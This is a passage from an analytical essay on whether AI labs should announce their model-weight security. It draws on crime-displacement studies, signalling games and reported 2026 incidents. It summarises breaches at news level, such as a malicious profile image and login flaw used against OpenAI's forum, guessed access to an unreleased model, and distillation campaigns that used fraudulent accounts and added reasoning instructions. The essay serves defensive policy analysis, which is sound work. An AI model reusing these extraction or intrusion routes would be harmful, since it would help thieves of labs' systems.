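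Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, also found no appreciable change in other crimes, so car thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary. The falls in individual cities are weaker evidence than the overall estimate, because crime was changing quickly for many reasons in those years.

Only about 2% of cars had a Lojack five years after it reached a city, according to University of Notre Dame's *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the research. So few devices could have such a large effect because many stolen cars go to workshops that take them apart, and each workshop handles many cars. If 3% of cars carry a tracker, a workshop that takes 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker (1 − 0.97^50), which can lead the police to the workshop. According to the NBER summary, Lojack led to the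 break-up of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles.

A thief of model weights steals far less often. If 3% of labs had a hidden alarm that would catch him, robbing two labs would expose him to a risk of only about 6%. The risk could be much higher inside one lab's network. An intruder who had to pass through 50 machines, each with a 3% chance of holding a hidden alarm, would face the same 78% risk as the workshop. As with air marshals, a lab could announce that it has hidden alarms without saying where they are, and other labs might benefit if intruders started to expect alarms everywhere.

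### The same tracker, with advertising

Thieves in Mexico knew which cars to avoid because Ford dealers advertised the models that had Lojack. Ford had an exclusive agreement to install it in new cars of certain models, first in one state and then in four. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to find out where the thieves went instead.

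| Group of cars | Thefts per year before | Estimated change | Margin (one standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models, states with Lojack | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Lojack models, other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models, states with Lojack | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 52%, which replaced about 18% of the thefts that Lojack had prevented. Nearly all of this increase seems to have happened in the nearest states, up to 320 kilometres away, where thefts of those models rose by 156%. The increases farther away were not statistically significant.

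Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves had switched to other models, but the margins in the table make this weak evidence that they hadn't. Thieves in the four Lojack states were already taking 3,873 cars of other models a year. If all 119 prevented thefts had moved to those cars, the total would have risen by only 3%, which the estimate is too imprecise to rule out. It is therefore safer to read 18% as the diversion he could detect than as all the diversion that took place.

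The result also changed between versions. In a 2008 draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of the thefts that Lojack averted. The fall in thefts of protected cars is similar in both versions (55% in the draft), so the evidence for deterrence is much firmer than the evidence on how many thieves moved elsewhere.

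The tracker deterred thieves even when they couldn't be sure it was working. Ford paid for the tracking service for the first year. After that, owners had to pay about $100 a year, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell which owners had renewed. The device reduced thefts by 51% in a car's first year and by 44% in its second. Some thieves may not have known that the service could lapse, but others probably decided that a 60% chance of a working tracker was too risky.

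Thieves went to another state to steal the same model, even though a different model was probably parked on the same street. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to the market for spare parts, since a part from one model often won't fit another. For an AI lab, the closest equivalent to the same car in another state is another copy of the same weights. Labs often run their AI models in cloud companies' data centres, so a lab that advertises the protection of its own servers might only divert thieves to a cloud company's servers, where the same weights could be easier to reach.

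### A list of who might be armed

Two disclosures of American gun permits come closer to the case of a lab that tells attackers about its defences. In December 2008, a newspaper in Memphis, Tennessee put a searchable database of the state's handgun permit holders online. Acquisti and Tucker (2010), in slides on *Guns, Privacy, and Crime*, report that the database got five page views a day that December and 589,697 views in February 2009, when a deadly shooting drew attention to it.

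Acquisti and Tucker (2022), in *Guns, Privacy, and Crime*, found that burglaries then fell in the zip codes with more permits and rose in those with fewer. Law Officer's *burglaries drop in areas with high gun permits* puts the changes at 1.7 fewer burglaries a week in the zip codes with the most permits and 1.5 more in those with the fewest. This looks like almost pure diversion, with burglars choosing different neighbourhoods but committing nearly as many burglaries. But it is hard to be sure the same burglars moved, because the data show where burglaries happened and not who committed them.

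The second disclosure produced contrary evidence. Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does the disclosure of gun ownership affect crime?*, studied the sudden release of the names and addresses of all handgun permit holders in two New York counties. Tannenbaum found little evidence that disclosure deterred crime, either against the permit holders themselves or through the ownership of guns around them. One might have expected a larger effect in New York than in Memphis, because a list of addresses is a more precise guide for burglars than a neighbourhood average.

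Guns are an awkward test of deterrence because burglars also like to steal them. A burglar who sees a permit on a public list learns that the owner might shoot him, but also that there may be a gun to steal while the owner is out. These effects could cancel out in one place and not in another, as with any protection that also reveals something worth stealing. The Memphis result is still useful to labs because the burglars apparently responded to publicity. The database had been available for about two months before it drew attention, so a security document that nobody reads may have little effect on attackers until a journalist writes about it.

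### Most crime prevention doesn't just move crime

Protecting one target does not always endanger others, despite the examples of the Mexican cars and the Memphis burglaries. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations of whether crime had moved, and in 27% they found the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the protected targets. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

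Much ordinary crime depends on a convenient opportunity, and a person who would steal an unlocked bicycle won't necessarily cross town to find another. Someone who wants to steal a frontier model has planned the theft, knows the names of the other labs, and can reach them all from the same desk. Diversion between labs should therefore be more common than the review's average suggests, though the review gives good reason not to assume that every attacker who gives up on one lab will target another.

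Attackers largely stop shifting to other targets when everyone adopts a protective measure. European Union rules required all new cars from 1998 to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops a thief from starting the engine. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that the device cut the chance of car theft in the Netherlands by about half on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who switched to cars without one.

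### Is one lab's model as good as another's?

An attacker will move from one lab to another only if the second lab's model would suit his purpose. If he wants a good general model to run without paying for it, any lab near the frontier may do. If he wants one unusual ability, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems, there might be only one lab worth attacking. Strong visible protection at that lab might deter him, but it wouldn't endanger the others. The same is true if he wants to find weaknesses in a particular lab's model because his enemies use it.

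Whether the attacker moves also depends on how much less the rivals' models are worth than the leader's. In the three-lab example, B attracts the attacker after A's announcement because its model is worth 80. If B's model were worth 35 and C's 30, the attacker would expect to net less than 4 at B and exactly 4 at C, so he would stay at A, where he could still net 5. A leader with a long lead can therefore advertise its protection without sending many attackers to its rivals, but the announcement is also less likely to drive them away.

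Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone may download. A stolen model is therefore worth only as much as it improves on what an attacker can get free. Suppose a free model is worth 65 to him. Stealing A's model then gains him 35 rather than 100, and stealing B's gains him 15. With the original chances of success, he can still expect a small profit at A, but B and C are no longer worth attacking. When A announces that his chance there has dropped to 10%, he gives up, whereas without the free model he would have moved on to another lab.

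Open-weight models are good enough to affect which labs are worth robbing, but they have not caught up with the best secret models. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led an index of general ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi said that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, slightly ahead of two other open-weight models. A lab whose secret model scores 45 probably has little that a thief would want, at least for general use. The labs most exposed to diversion are those whose models score between the best free model and the leader's, particularly if their security is weaker than the leader's. A low score does not guarantee safety, because a general index may miss a specialised model with a rare and dangerous ability.

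Everything so far assumes that the attacker has to choose one lab. An attacker with enough staff and money could attack all three, since he expects a net gain from each attack. A's announcement then doesn't divert him, because he was already attacking B and C and still expects to net 5 at A. If the value of each model to him doesn't depend on whether he has the others, the upgrade lowers the average theft from 65 to 45 whether A announces it or hides it. In practice, stealing one model would make him less keen on the others, so he might stop after his first success.

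A well-funded attacker may also change methods instead of targets. Bono considers a defender who gets better at connecting warning signs from different parts of its systems. An ordinary attacker might leave, but one with much to gain, such as a state, would stay and switch to a simpler attack that leaves fewer signs to connect. A lab may regard this as progress, since the simpler attack is less likely to work, but the disappearance of elaborate attacks doesn't prove that the attacker has gone.

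### What a theft from B costs A

Lab A's average loss after its announcement is zero only if a theft from B doesn't hurt A, which is doubtful if the thief is a competitor or a government that wants to catch up. Suppose the thief already has a model worth 40, so A leads him by 60. He would gain 40 by stealing B's model and 60 by stealing A's. If A announces its upgrade, he still moves to B, where he has a 25% chance of success, and A's lead shrinks by 10 on average. If A hides the upgrade, he attacks A with a 10% chance of success, and A's lead shrinks by only 6 on average.

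A lab that cares mainly about its lead over this attacker should therefore keep quiet about its security, even though he will then attack it. A lab that cares more about the embarrassment, investigation and loss of customers after a break-in would rather he attacked B. Many labs presumably care about both. If the thief does serious harm with B's model, A may also face new laws and a more suspicious public, even though its own security never failed.

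If a thief stole B's model, A would become a less tempting target for him, because A's model would then gain him only 20 more. That would be little comfort to A, which would be safer only because its lead had shrunk.

Google DeepMind acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Framework that a safeguard does much less for society if only some developers adopt it. The three labs show why. If all of them publicly cut the attacker's chance of success to 10%, he would expect to net 5 from attacking A, 3 from B and nothing from C. He would attack A and steal 10 on average, the same as when A hardened in secret, but this result wouldn't depend on secrecy. To make him give up, the labs would have to get his chance below 5% at A, 6.25% at B and 10% at C. B and C wouldn't need security as strong as A's, but they would need enough to make stealing what they hold unprofitable.

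Google DeepMind may treat matching other developers' protection as adequate. Matching keeps a lab from being the obvious weak point, but it doesn't make the lab safe if the others are also weak. If A only matched B's 25%, the attacker would still expect to net 20 at A and 15 at B, so he would keep attacking A.

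## Who attacks AI labs, and would an announcement change their plans?

The thief in the three-lab example wanted whichever model offered the best return, but real intruders have wanted an early look at an unreleased model, a reward for finding a flaw, or training data for a rival chatbot. Outsiders have no regular counts of attempted break-ins, so they can only study what the attackers probably knew beforehand, and how they got in, in the incidents that became public.

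### People who are curious or want credit

Tech Brew (2026) reported that an online group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on April 7, 2026. The group seems to have been mostly curious. According to The Next Web, its members use a private channel on the chat service Discord to gather intelligence on unreleased AI models.

The break-in took very little money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

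Anthropic announced the model that day, which probably affected the timing. But people who collect news of unreleased models may well have known about Mythos already, because *Fortune* had reported on it after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database. They would have learned little from a claim about how well Anthropic guards its weights, because they wanted to use the model, not copy it.

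Three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI through its community forum in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, they uploaded a malicious image as a profile picture, which let them run commands on the forum's server. A flaw in the login system then let them pose as an OpenAI employee whose account was connected to the company's private code. They proposed a harmless change to the code as proof and reported their findings. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500.

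The researchers who broke into OpenAI also found flaws at Slack, Zoom and Meta during a two-month project on how software handles certain image files, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. The project cost less than $3,000 in AI tokens. The researchers had failed with Claude Opus 4.8. Once Anthropic released Opus 5, they succeeded in "less than 72 hours", according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). So a lab's claim about which attackers it can stop may go out of date when somebody, possibly the lab itself, releases a model that is better at hacking.

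In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know what the hacker wanted. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* article, reports that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They told employees about the breach in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. It became public in July 2024 because two people talked to a reporter, and similar breaches may still be secret.

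### Criminals

A criminal gang would find it hard to profit from stolen model weights. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if a thief sold public access to a stolen model, the original lab would undercut them because it has far more computing power. Another country might pay $100 million or more for the weights, though Banerjee isn't sure they would be worth that. The seller would also have to find a government that wanted the weights and couldn't steal them itself.

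Personal data and passwords are much easier to sell or use for extortion. The hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Nvidia in 2022, along with 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by the head of the nonprofit Palisade Research. The group got in by deceiving people, without any advanced hacking tools. Lapsus$ also carried out the attack on Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. It chose Mercor deliberately, got in through a compromised open-source tool and allegedly took about four terabytes of data.

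Other people make money from a lab's models without breaking into anything. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that, according to Anthropic, some networks resell access to Claude where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic says these networks control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, set up with false identities and stolen payment methods.

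Criminals should be the easiest attackers to deter, since they want a profit and have plenty of other targets. But judging by what they have taken so far, few of them plan to steal model weights, so announcing that the weights are well protected would do little to change their plans. To deter them, a lab would presumably do better to describe how it protects customer data and detects false accounts. Criminals could become more interested in weights if a government offered them enough money.

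### Companies that copy a model by questioning it

A company can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. Labs do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from building competing models this way.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations. A later Anthropic report named seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*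 (2026). Every request included an added instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and the operators used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a September 8 advisory. However, the agencies may have relied partly on what the labs told them.

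A copier is already a customer and knows what the model can do, but it watches for new releases. Anthropic caught the Chinese company MiniMax while its copying campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

What Anthropic said about its defences seems to have had much less effect. Its February post named the companies and described new tools for detecting them, stricter checks on accounts and planned countermeasures. Two of the companies it named then appeared in the later report with far larger numbers:

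| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the later report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |

Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the February report doesn't give the periods it covers. But public exposure and a list of defences didn't make these two companies stop.

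Defences that worked did change the copiers' behaviour. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut copying by 90% to 99%. It had also started charging for some of the requests it blocks, which raises the cost of each failed attempt, one of the factors that determine when an attacker gives up. Zhipu, another of the seven, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards were spoiling its results, and switched to an older Claude model and to another lab's model. Anthropic can't count copying that it doesn't detect, and it admitted that it hadn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the defences.

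There are also signs that copiers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Anonymous sources quoted in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Nobody has published technical records confirming this, and Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation. OpenAI did say on September 30 that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked a core group of accounts to people connected with Moonshot. That campaign dated back to July, so Anthropic's later restrictions can't explain all of it.

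If the reports are right, this is the clearest case so far of attackers moving between AI labs because of security. Zhipu learned about the protection by running into it, which carries almost no risk for a copier. A thief who wants weights takes a bigger risk by testing a lab's defences, because a failed break-in can expose his tools or get him caught. He may therefore pay more attention to what the lab says about its security.

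### Insiders

An employee who can already read the weights doesn't have to break in. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND researcher, asked how many employees a lab's chief executive could really trust. If 50 people can read the weights, and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With ten people it would be about 82%. This assumes that each person decides independently. The 98% is only an illustration, and a lab might be able to trust its staff more than that.

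Insiders can have almost any motive that outsiders have, and someone may also bribe or threaten them. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

Insiders know from their work how valuable a lab's models are, so they can't learn much about that from a public security claim. They could still learn something about the risk of stealing them. An engineer may not know how closely the security team watches downloads, or that copying the weights now requires a second person's approval. But a lab can tell its staff this privately. Announcing it publicly may mainly affect people who want to recruit an insider, because they would learn that they need two insiders.

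### What came before the attacks

Here are the publicly known incidents in order, leaving out those in which a lab's own AI agents were the intruders.

| Date | What happened | News beforehand | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker copied OpenAI employees' discussions | ChatGPT's success | Internal messaging system |
| By February 2026 | Three Chinese companies copied Claude | New Claude models | Fraudulent accounts |
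| By April 7, 2026 | Lapsus$ stole data from Mercor | No obvious link | Compromised open-source tool |
| April 7, 2026 | An online group used Mythos | Announcement of Mythos that day | A contractor's access and a guessed location |
| May to July 2026 | Alibaba and others copied Claude | New Claude models; Anthropic's post on its defences | Fraudulent accounts |
| July 25, 2026 | Researchers reached OpenAI's private code | Release of a better model for hacking | Forum software and a login flaw |
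| From July 2026 | Copiers sought OpenAI's hidden reasoning | No obvious link | A network of accounts |
| Reported in October 2026 | DeepSeek and Moonshot copied GPT-6 Astra (unconfirmed) | Astra's release; tighter defences at Anthropic | Reportedly its public interface |

More of these incidents followed capability news than security news. That is weak evidence by itself, because labs now release models so often that almost any attack will follow a launch. The case for a link is strongest for the Mythos and MiniMax incidents, which happened within a day of the launches.

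OpenAI's offer to pay for reported flaws is the only security announcement that seems to have influenced any of the attackers. It attracted an attack, but the flaw was fixed as a result.

In 2026, intruders reached Mythos through a contractor and OpenAI's code through another company's forum software, while Lapsus$ stole from a supplier without having to enter a lab. Labs advertise encrypted checkpoints and limits on outbound traffic, which protect model weights, but none of these attackers is known to have got near the weights. Reading every security post the labs published would have done very little to help or hinder an attacker using these routes.

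The table includes no known theft of a frontier lab's weights, and none of the labs that were broken into blamed a foreign intelligence service. Such a service would be the most likely attacker to steal weights and the least likely to get caught.

### State services

Some states can afford almost any single operation. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* says that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. But states can't spend that much on every target. The Palisade talk argues that the most advanced intelligence services can break into almost anything but have to choose their targets, because once a defender notices and fixes a previously unknown software flaw, replacing it can cost the attacker millions of dollars. Some states can get these flaws more cheaply than others. Nevo says that Chinese rules require researchers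 and companies with any presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers.

A state also has different reasons from a criminal for stealing weights. Banerjee thinks the most valuable target would be an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, because a country that was behind could use it to help develop its own next model. The state wouldn't need to find a buyer, and it would probably keep the theft secret, since being caught would harm its relations with other countries.

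State intelligence services have better sources on a lab than its blog, including employees, suppliers and systems they have already broken into. Most of their operations never come to light, according to the speaker at Palisade, who cites leaked records of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that list many targets that never appeared in any public report. So the lack of a publicly known state theft from an AI lab is very weak evidence that none has happened.

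A security claim could still matter to a state if it moved the lab down the list of targets, but it would have to be about protection against states, and the labs don't claim that. A *Financial Times* report from December 4, 2026, summarized by Reuters in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, cited two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant for criminal gangs and insiders. Reuters couldn't verify this, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its security wasn't enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers with advanced techniques. Anthropic agreed in its reply to the *Financial Times* that it needed to invest more against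 such threats, while OpenAI said it had many layers of protection, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

Two days before the report, the NSA had warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. Any service that reads other countries' messages would want to know how the companies made those discoveries. Within one week, the world heard that the labs had something very valuable to spies and that their security probably couldn't keep spies out. This news seems more likely to mark the labs as targets than anything in their own security posts. Rival services may have known both things already, in which case the news changed little, but outsiders can't check.

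### If a rival can't steal, will it race?

If a lab convinced a rival state that its weights were safe from theft, the state might spend more on building a similar model of its own.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose two states are racing to build a very powerful AI model. Being the only one to have it is worth 100, sharing it with the rival is worth 60, and being the only one without it is worth nothing. If the loser has a 50% chance of stealing the model, the expected value is 80 for the winner and 30 for the loser. If better security cuts that chance to 10%, those values become 96 and 6. The gap between winning and losing grows from 50 to 90, and so does the most that either state would give up to turn certain defeat into certain victory.

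This argument depends on what the rival believes. A state that wrongly thinks it can steal the model has less reason to race, so hardening security in secret would delay the race, while announcing it would speed the race up. By the same logic, Anthropic's admission that it can't yet stop state hackers gives rivals a reason to worry less about losing the race, but it also encourages them to steal.

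There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large. A leader with well-protected weights could use part of its lead for safety work, but if a rival could have the model within weeks, stopping for that work would lose the lead. If Banerjee is right about models that speed up AI research, stealing one would also help a state to race.

The companies accused of copying Claude don't seem to treat copying as a substitute for their own work, either. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research new model designs. These are companies rather than governments, but a state would probably also copy models while doing its own research.

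Sabotage is the other worry. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would disrupt a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive lead, using covert cyberattacks if possible and attacks on data centres if necessary. They think the threat could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation has, because each state would expect a bid for dominance to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

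A state that can steal a rival's model has less need to destroy it, so if weight security makes theft look hopeless, sabotage becomes relatively more attractive. Sabotage is also often easier. A thief has to move terabytes out of a data centre without anyone noticing, but a saboteur only has to get something harmful in or cut the power, and limiting outbound traffic prevents neither. Iran took security at its Natanz nuclear plant very seriously, and its enemies damaged the plant anyway. But sabotage is hard to hide for long and may start a conflict, so a state that couldn't steal the model wouldn't resort to it lightly.

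Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks better defenses than such threats are possible. He thinks labs can protect weights even against states, because the files are huge and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Companies already guard the private keys behind secure internet connections, even though billions of people rely on those keys every day and they would be worth billions to a thief. He wants governments and labs to share the cost of similar protection for the most capable models, until stealing one costs much more than recreating it.

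Accepting that goal means partly accepting the point about racing. Brundage says that security has made building a nuclear weapon a better option than stealing one, and several countries have built their own. A state that can't steal a model will recreate it if it has the chips and the people. Brundage expects export controls on chips to keep China behind, which would make recreation slow. But he suspects that protecting most of the know-how behind the models would cost too much. A rival that can't steal the weights could steal that know-how and use it to train its own model.

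None of this is urgent while labs are at RAND's third security level. Until a lab gets much closer to the top level, a security announcement is unlikely to persuade a capable state to race or turn to sabotage, because the state can still expect to steal from the lab. The Palisade talk cites RAND's suggestion that some of the research needed for the top level could take five years, and includes a guess that reaching it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

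## What can a lab publish that attackers will believe but cannot use?

A lab that could stop a foreign intelligence service would still have trouble convincing that service of it. Any lab can write that its weights are safe, whether or not it is true. Economists call such a claim cheap talk. The lab could prove its claim by publishing its network layout, its access lists and the location of its alarms, but those would greatly help an intruder. It needs to publish something that a badly protected lab couldn't, and that an intruder can't use to plan a theft.

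### What a weak lab couldn't afford

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that people can believe a message if it costs a dishonest sender more than an honest one. In its best-known example, employers can see a worker's education but not their ability. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Each unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1, because studying is harder for the less able. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the able worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't get the education. Employers can then trust education as a sign of ability, even if it teaches nothing useful.

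A lab could send a costly signal of this kind by offering a prize. Suppose it stores a harmless dummy file alongside its weights and will pay anyone who manages to copy it. Being believed would bring the lab $2 million in extra business. A well-protected lab has a 10% chance of having to pay, and a badly protected one has an 80% chance. A prize of $5 million then costs the strong lab $500,000 on average and the weak lab $4 million, so only the strong lab offers it. Any prize between $2.5 million and $20 million would separate them. A prize of $1 million would prove nothing, because the weak lab could afford it too. (All these numbers are invented.)

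A lab can't prove its security is strong just by spending a lot on it. Anthropic gave up a lot of product development when it moved engineers to security work, but a lab with poor security could have done the same and given up about as much. Such a move shows that a lab has something it wants to protect, which does more to mark it as a target than to prove it is secure. A very large prize has the same drawback, since a lab that offers $20 million for a successful break-in presumably thinks its weights are worth more than that. Labs could avoid this by all offering the same prize.

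Attackers have more reason to believe a lab when it admits a weakness. No lab wins customers by falsely saying that it can't stop state hackers, so people tend to believe Anthropic when it says something like this. An admission may also make the lab's other claims a little more believable, though the most capable attackers learn from it that they have a chance.

### What bluffing can achieve

A claim of strength can affect attackers even if they can't check it. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a defender who can make such a claim without spending anything. Strength here mostly means the power to retaliate, though the model can also describe a defender who stops an attack in progress. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, relying on an alarm that misses some attacks and sometimes goes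 off when there is no attack.

If attackers believed every claim, some defenders would gain by lying, so defenders can't all be honest in equilibrium. There is always an equilibrium in which attackers ignore the claims. Under some conditions, another exists in which strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones sometimes bluff. In one of the paper's examples, 40% of defenders are strong. By its formulas, the weak ones bluff 44% of the time, so a claim of strength is true 60% of the time. The chance of an attack is 71.5%, compared with 77.2% when attackers ignore the claims.

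The reduction in attacks comes from admissions of weakness, not claims of strength. The formulas imply that attackers strike 41% of the time after an admission of weakness and 87% of the time after a claim of strength. A defender who has admitted weakness retaliates only after an alarm, which gives the attacker a reason to hold back. If the defender has claimed to be strong, the attacker gains nothing by staying away, because retaliation comes with or without an alarm. This part of the result hardly applies to AI labs, which don't retaliate against people who may have done nothing. More generally, attackers discount claims that anyone could make, so such claims make only a small difference.

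In another example, the claims raise the chance of an attack from 26% to 72.9%, but the defender ends up slightly better off because it retaliates against innocent parties less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong. The published version, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), describes this as luring the attacker. A lab might want to lure intruders towards a decoy to study their methods. Doing this with real weights would be reckless, because catching most thieves doesn't make up for one who gets away with the files.

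*Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) discusses a more calculated kind of bluff. Suppose guards can watch a target only 20% of the time. A thief gains 5 if the guards are away and loses 10 if they are there, so he expects to gain 2 and always attacks. The defender then puts up a warning sign whenever the guards are there and half the time when they aren't. Only a third of the warnings are true, but a thief who sees one now expects to gain nothing by attacking. If he stays away when he sees a sign, he attacks only the 40% of the time when there isn't one.

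In online experiments, people frequently attacked despite warnings of this kind. Cooney and colleagues suggest giving fewer warnings, and sometimes giving none even when a target is defended, so that attackers can't assume an target without a warning is undefended. A lab can do something similar by leaving some of its real protections out of its announcements. It has less to gain from inventing protections, because attackers who discover a false claim will stop believing the true ones too.

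### When it pays to keep quiet

Some defenders can prove how well protected they are but would do better to hide it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naive Offenders* (Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser, 2018) examines whether a law-enforcement authority should reveal how much effort it puts into catching offenders, as Frankfurt's public transport authority did when it announced that it had 52% more ticket inspectors. In the model, sophisticated offenders always know how much effort the authority is making. Naive offenders know only if the authority tells them, and otherwise rely on a fixed guess.

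Hidden enforcement deters only sophisticated offenders, so an authority that keeps quiet also enforces less. Its best policy is either to enforce more and announce it, or to enforce less and say nothing. Saying nothing is always better if naive offenders already expect more enforcement than the authority would choose to announce.

In an extension, announcing the effort also helps offenders avoid detection. The authority should then keep quiet if nearly all offenders are sophisticated, because they already know about the effort and the announcement only helps them. It may also do better to keep quiet if nearly all are naive. Announcing can be worthwhile when there are both kinds and the naive offenders underestimate the risk. For an AI lab, intelligence services are roughly the sophisticated offenders and hobbyists the naive ones. A lab that worries only about intelligence services should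 be reluctant to publish anything that helps them, while one that also attracts many overconfident hobbyists has more reason to publish.

None of the offenders in this model learns anything from silence, but real attackers might. If they know that labs announce good security and hide bad security, they can guess that a silent lab has bad security. Suppose four labs could stop 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of attacks, and each can prove its own figure. If all four stay silent, attackers assume each stops the average, 50%. The two best labs do better by proving their figures, which lowers the average for the silent labs to 30%. The lab at 40% then has a reason to prove its figure too, and attackers can work out that the last lab is at 20%. This reasoning fails if the labs can't prove their figures, or if the proof would reveal too much.

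Silence is more useful for hiding what the weights are worth. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) studies a defender who knows something the attacker doesn't, such as the value of a target. Some defenders do better by keeping quiet or lying about their defences, even when telling the truth would be cheaper, because they can pass for a defender who is less worth attacking. The earlier work it builds on recommends telling the truth when the defender has no such private information. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) finds a similar advantage for secrecy in a one-round game.

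If the game is repeated and the attacker learns at the start of each round what the defender did in the previous one, secrecy or deception can work for only one round, because he can then compare what the defender said with what it did. In the same way, a lab's secret about an unreleased model would last only until the model is released or an employee talks. This is a good argument for temporary secrecy but a poor one for lying, because a lie to attackers would also deceive the lab's customers and regulators, and many of its employees would know about it.

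### Five ways to prove a claim

Labs have several ways to back up what they say about their security.

| Method | What it shows | What it gives away | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | An expert compared the lab with a standard | Little, if the details stay private | The lab chooses and pays the auditor |
| Published test results | How far a given team got | Weaknesses the lab hasn't fixed | The testers are worse than real thieves |
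| Bug bounty | Whether people who want the reward have found flaws | Which systems the lab wants tested | Thieves can earn more elsewhere |
| Published design | Whether the plan is sound | How the system fits together | The real system differs from the plan |
| Security seal | The site passed an automated scan | When the site stops passing | The scan misses most flaws |

An audit seems the most promising option, because the auditor can see everything and publish only the verdict. But how informative the verdict is depends on the standard. Common certificates such as ISO 27001 cover how a company manages security, not which kinds of attacker it can stop. An audit could support a lab's claim to meet RAND's SL3 only if the auditor had tested the lab against that level.

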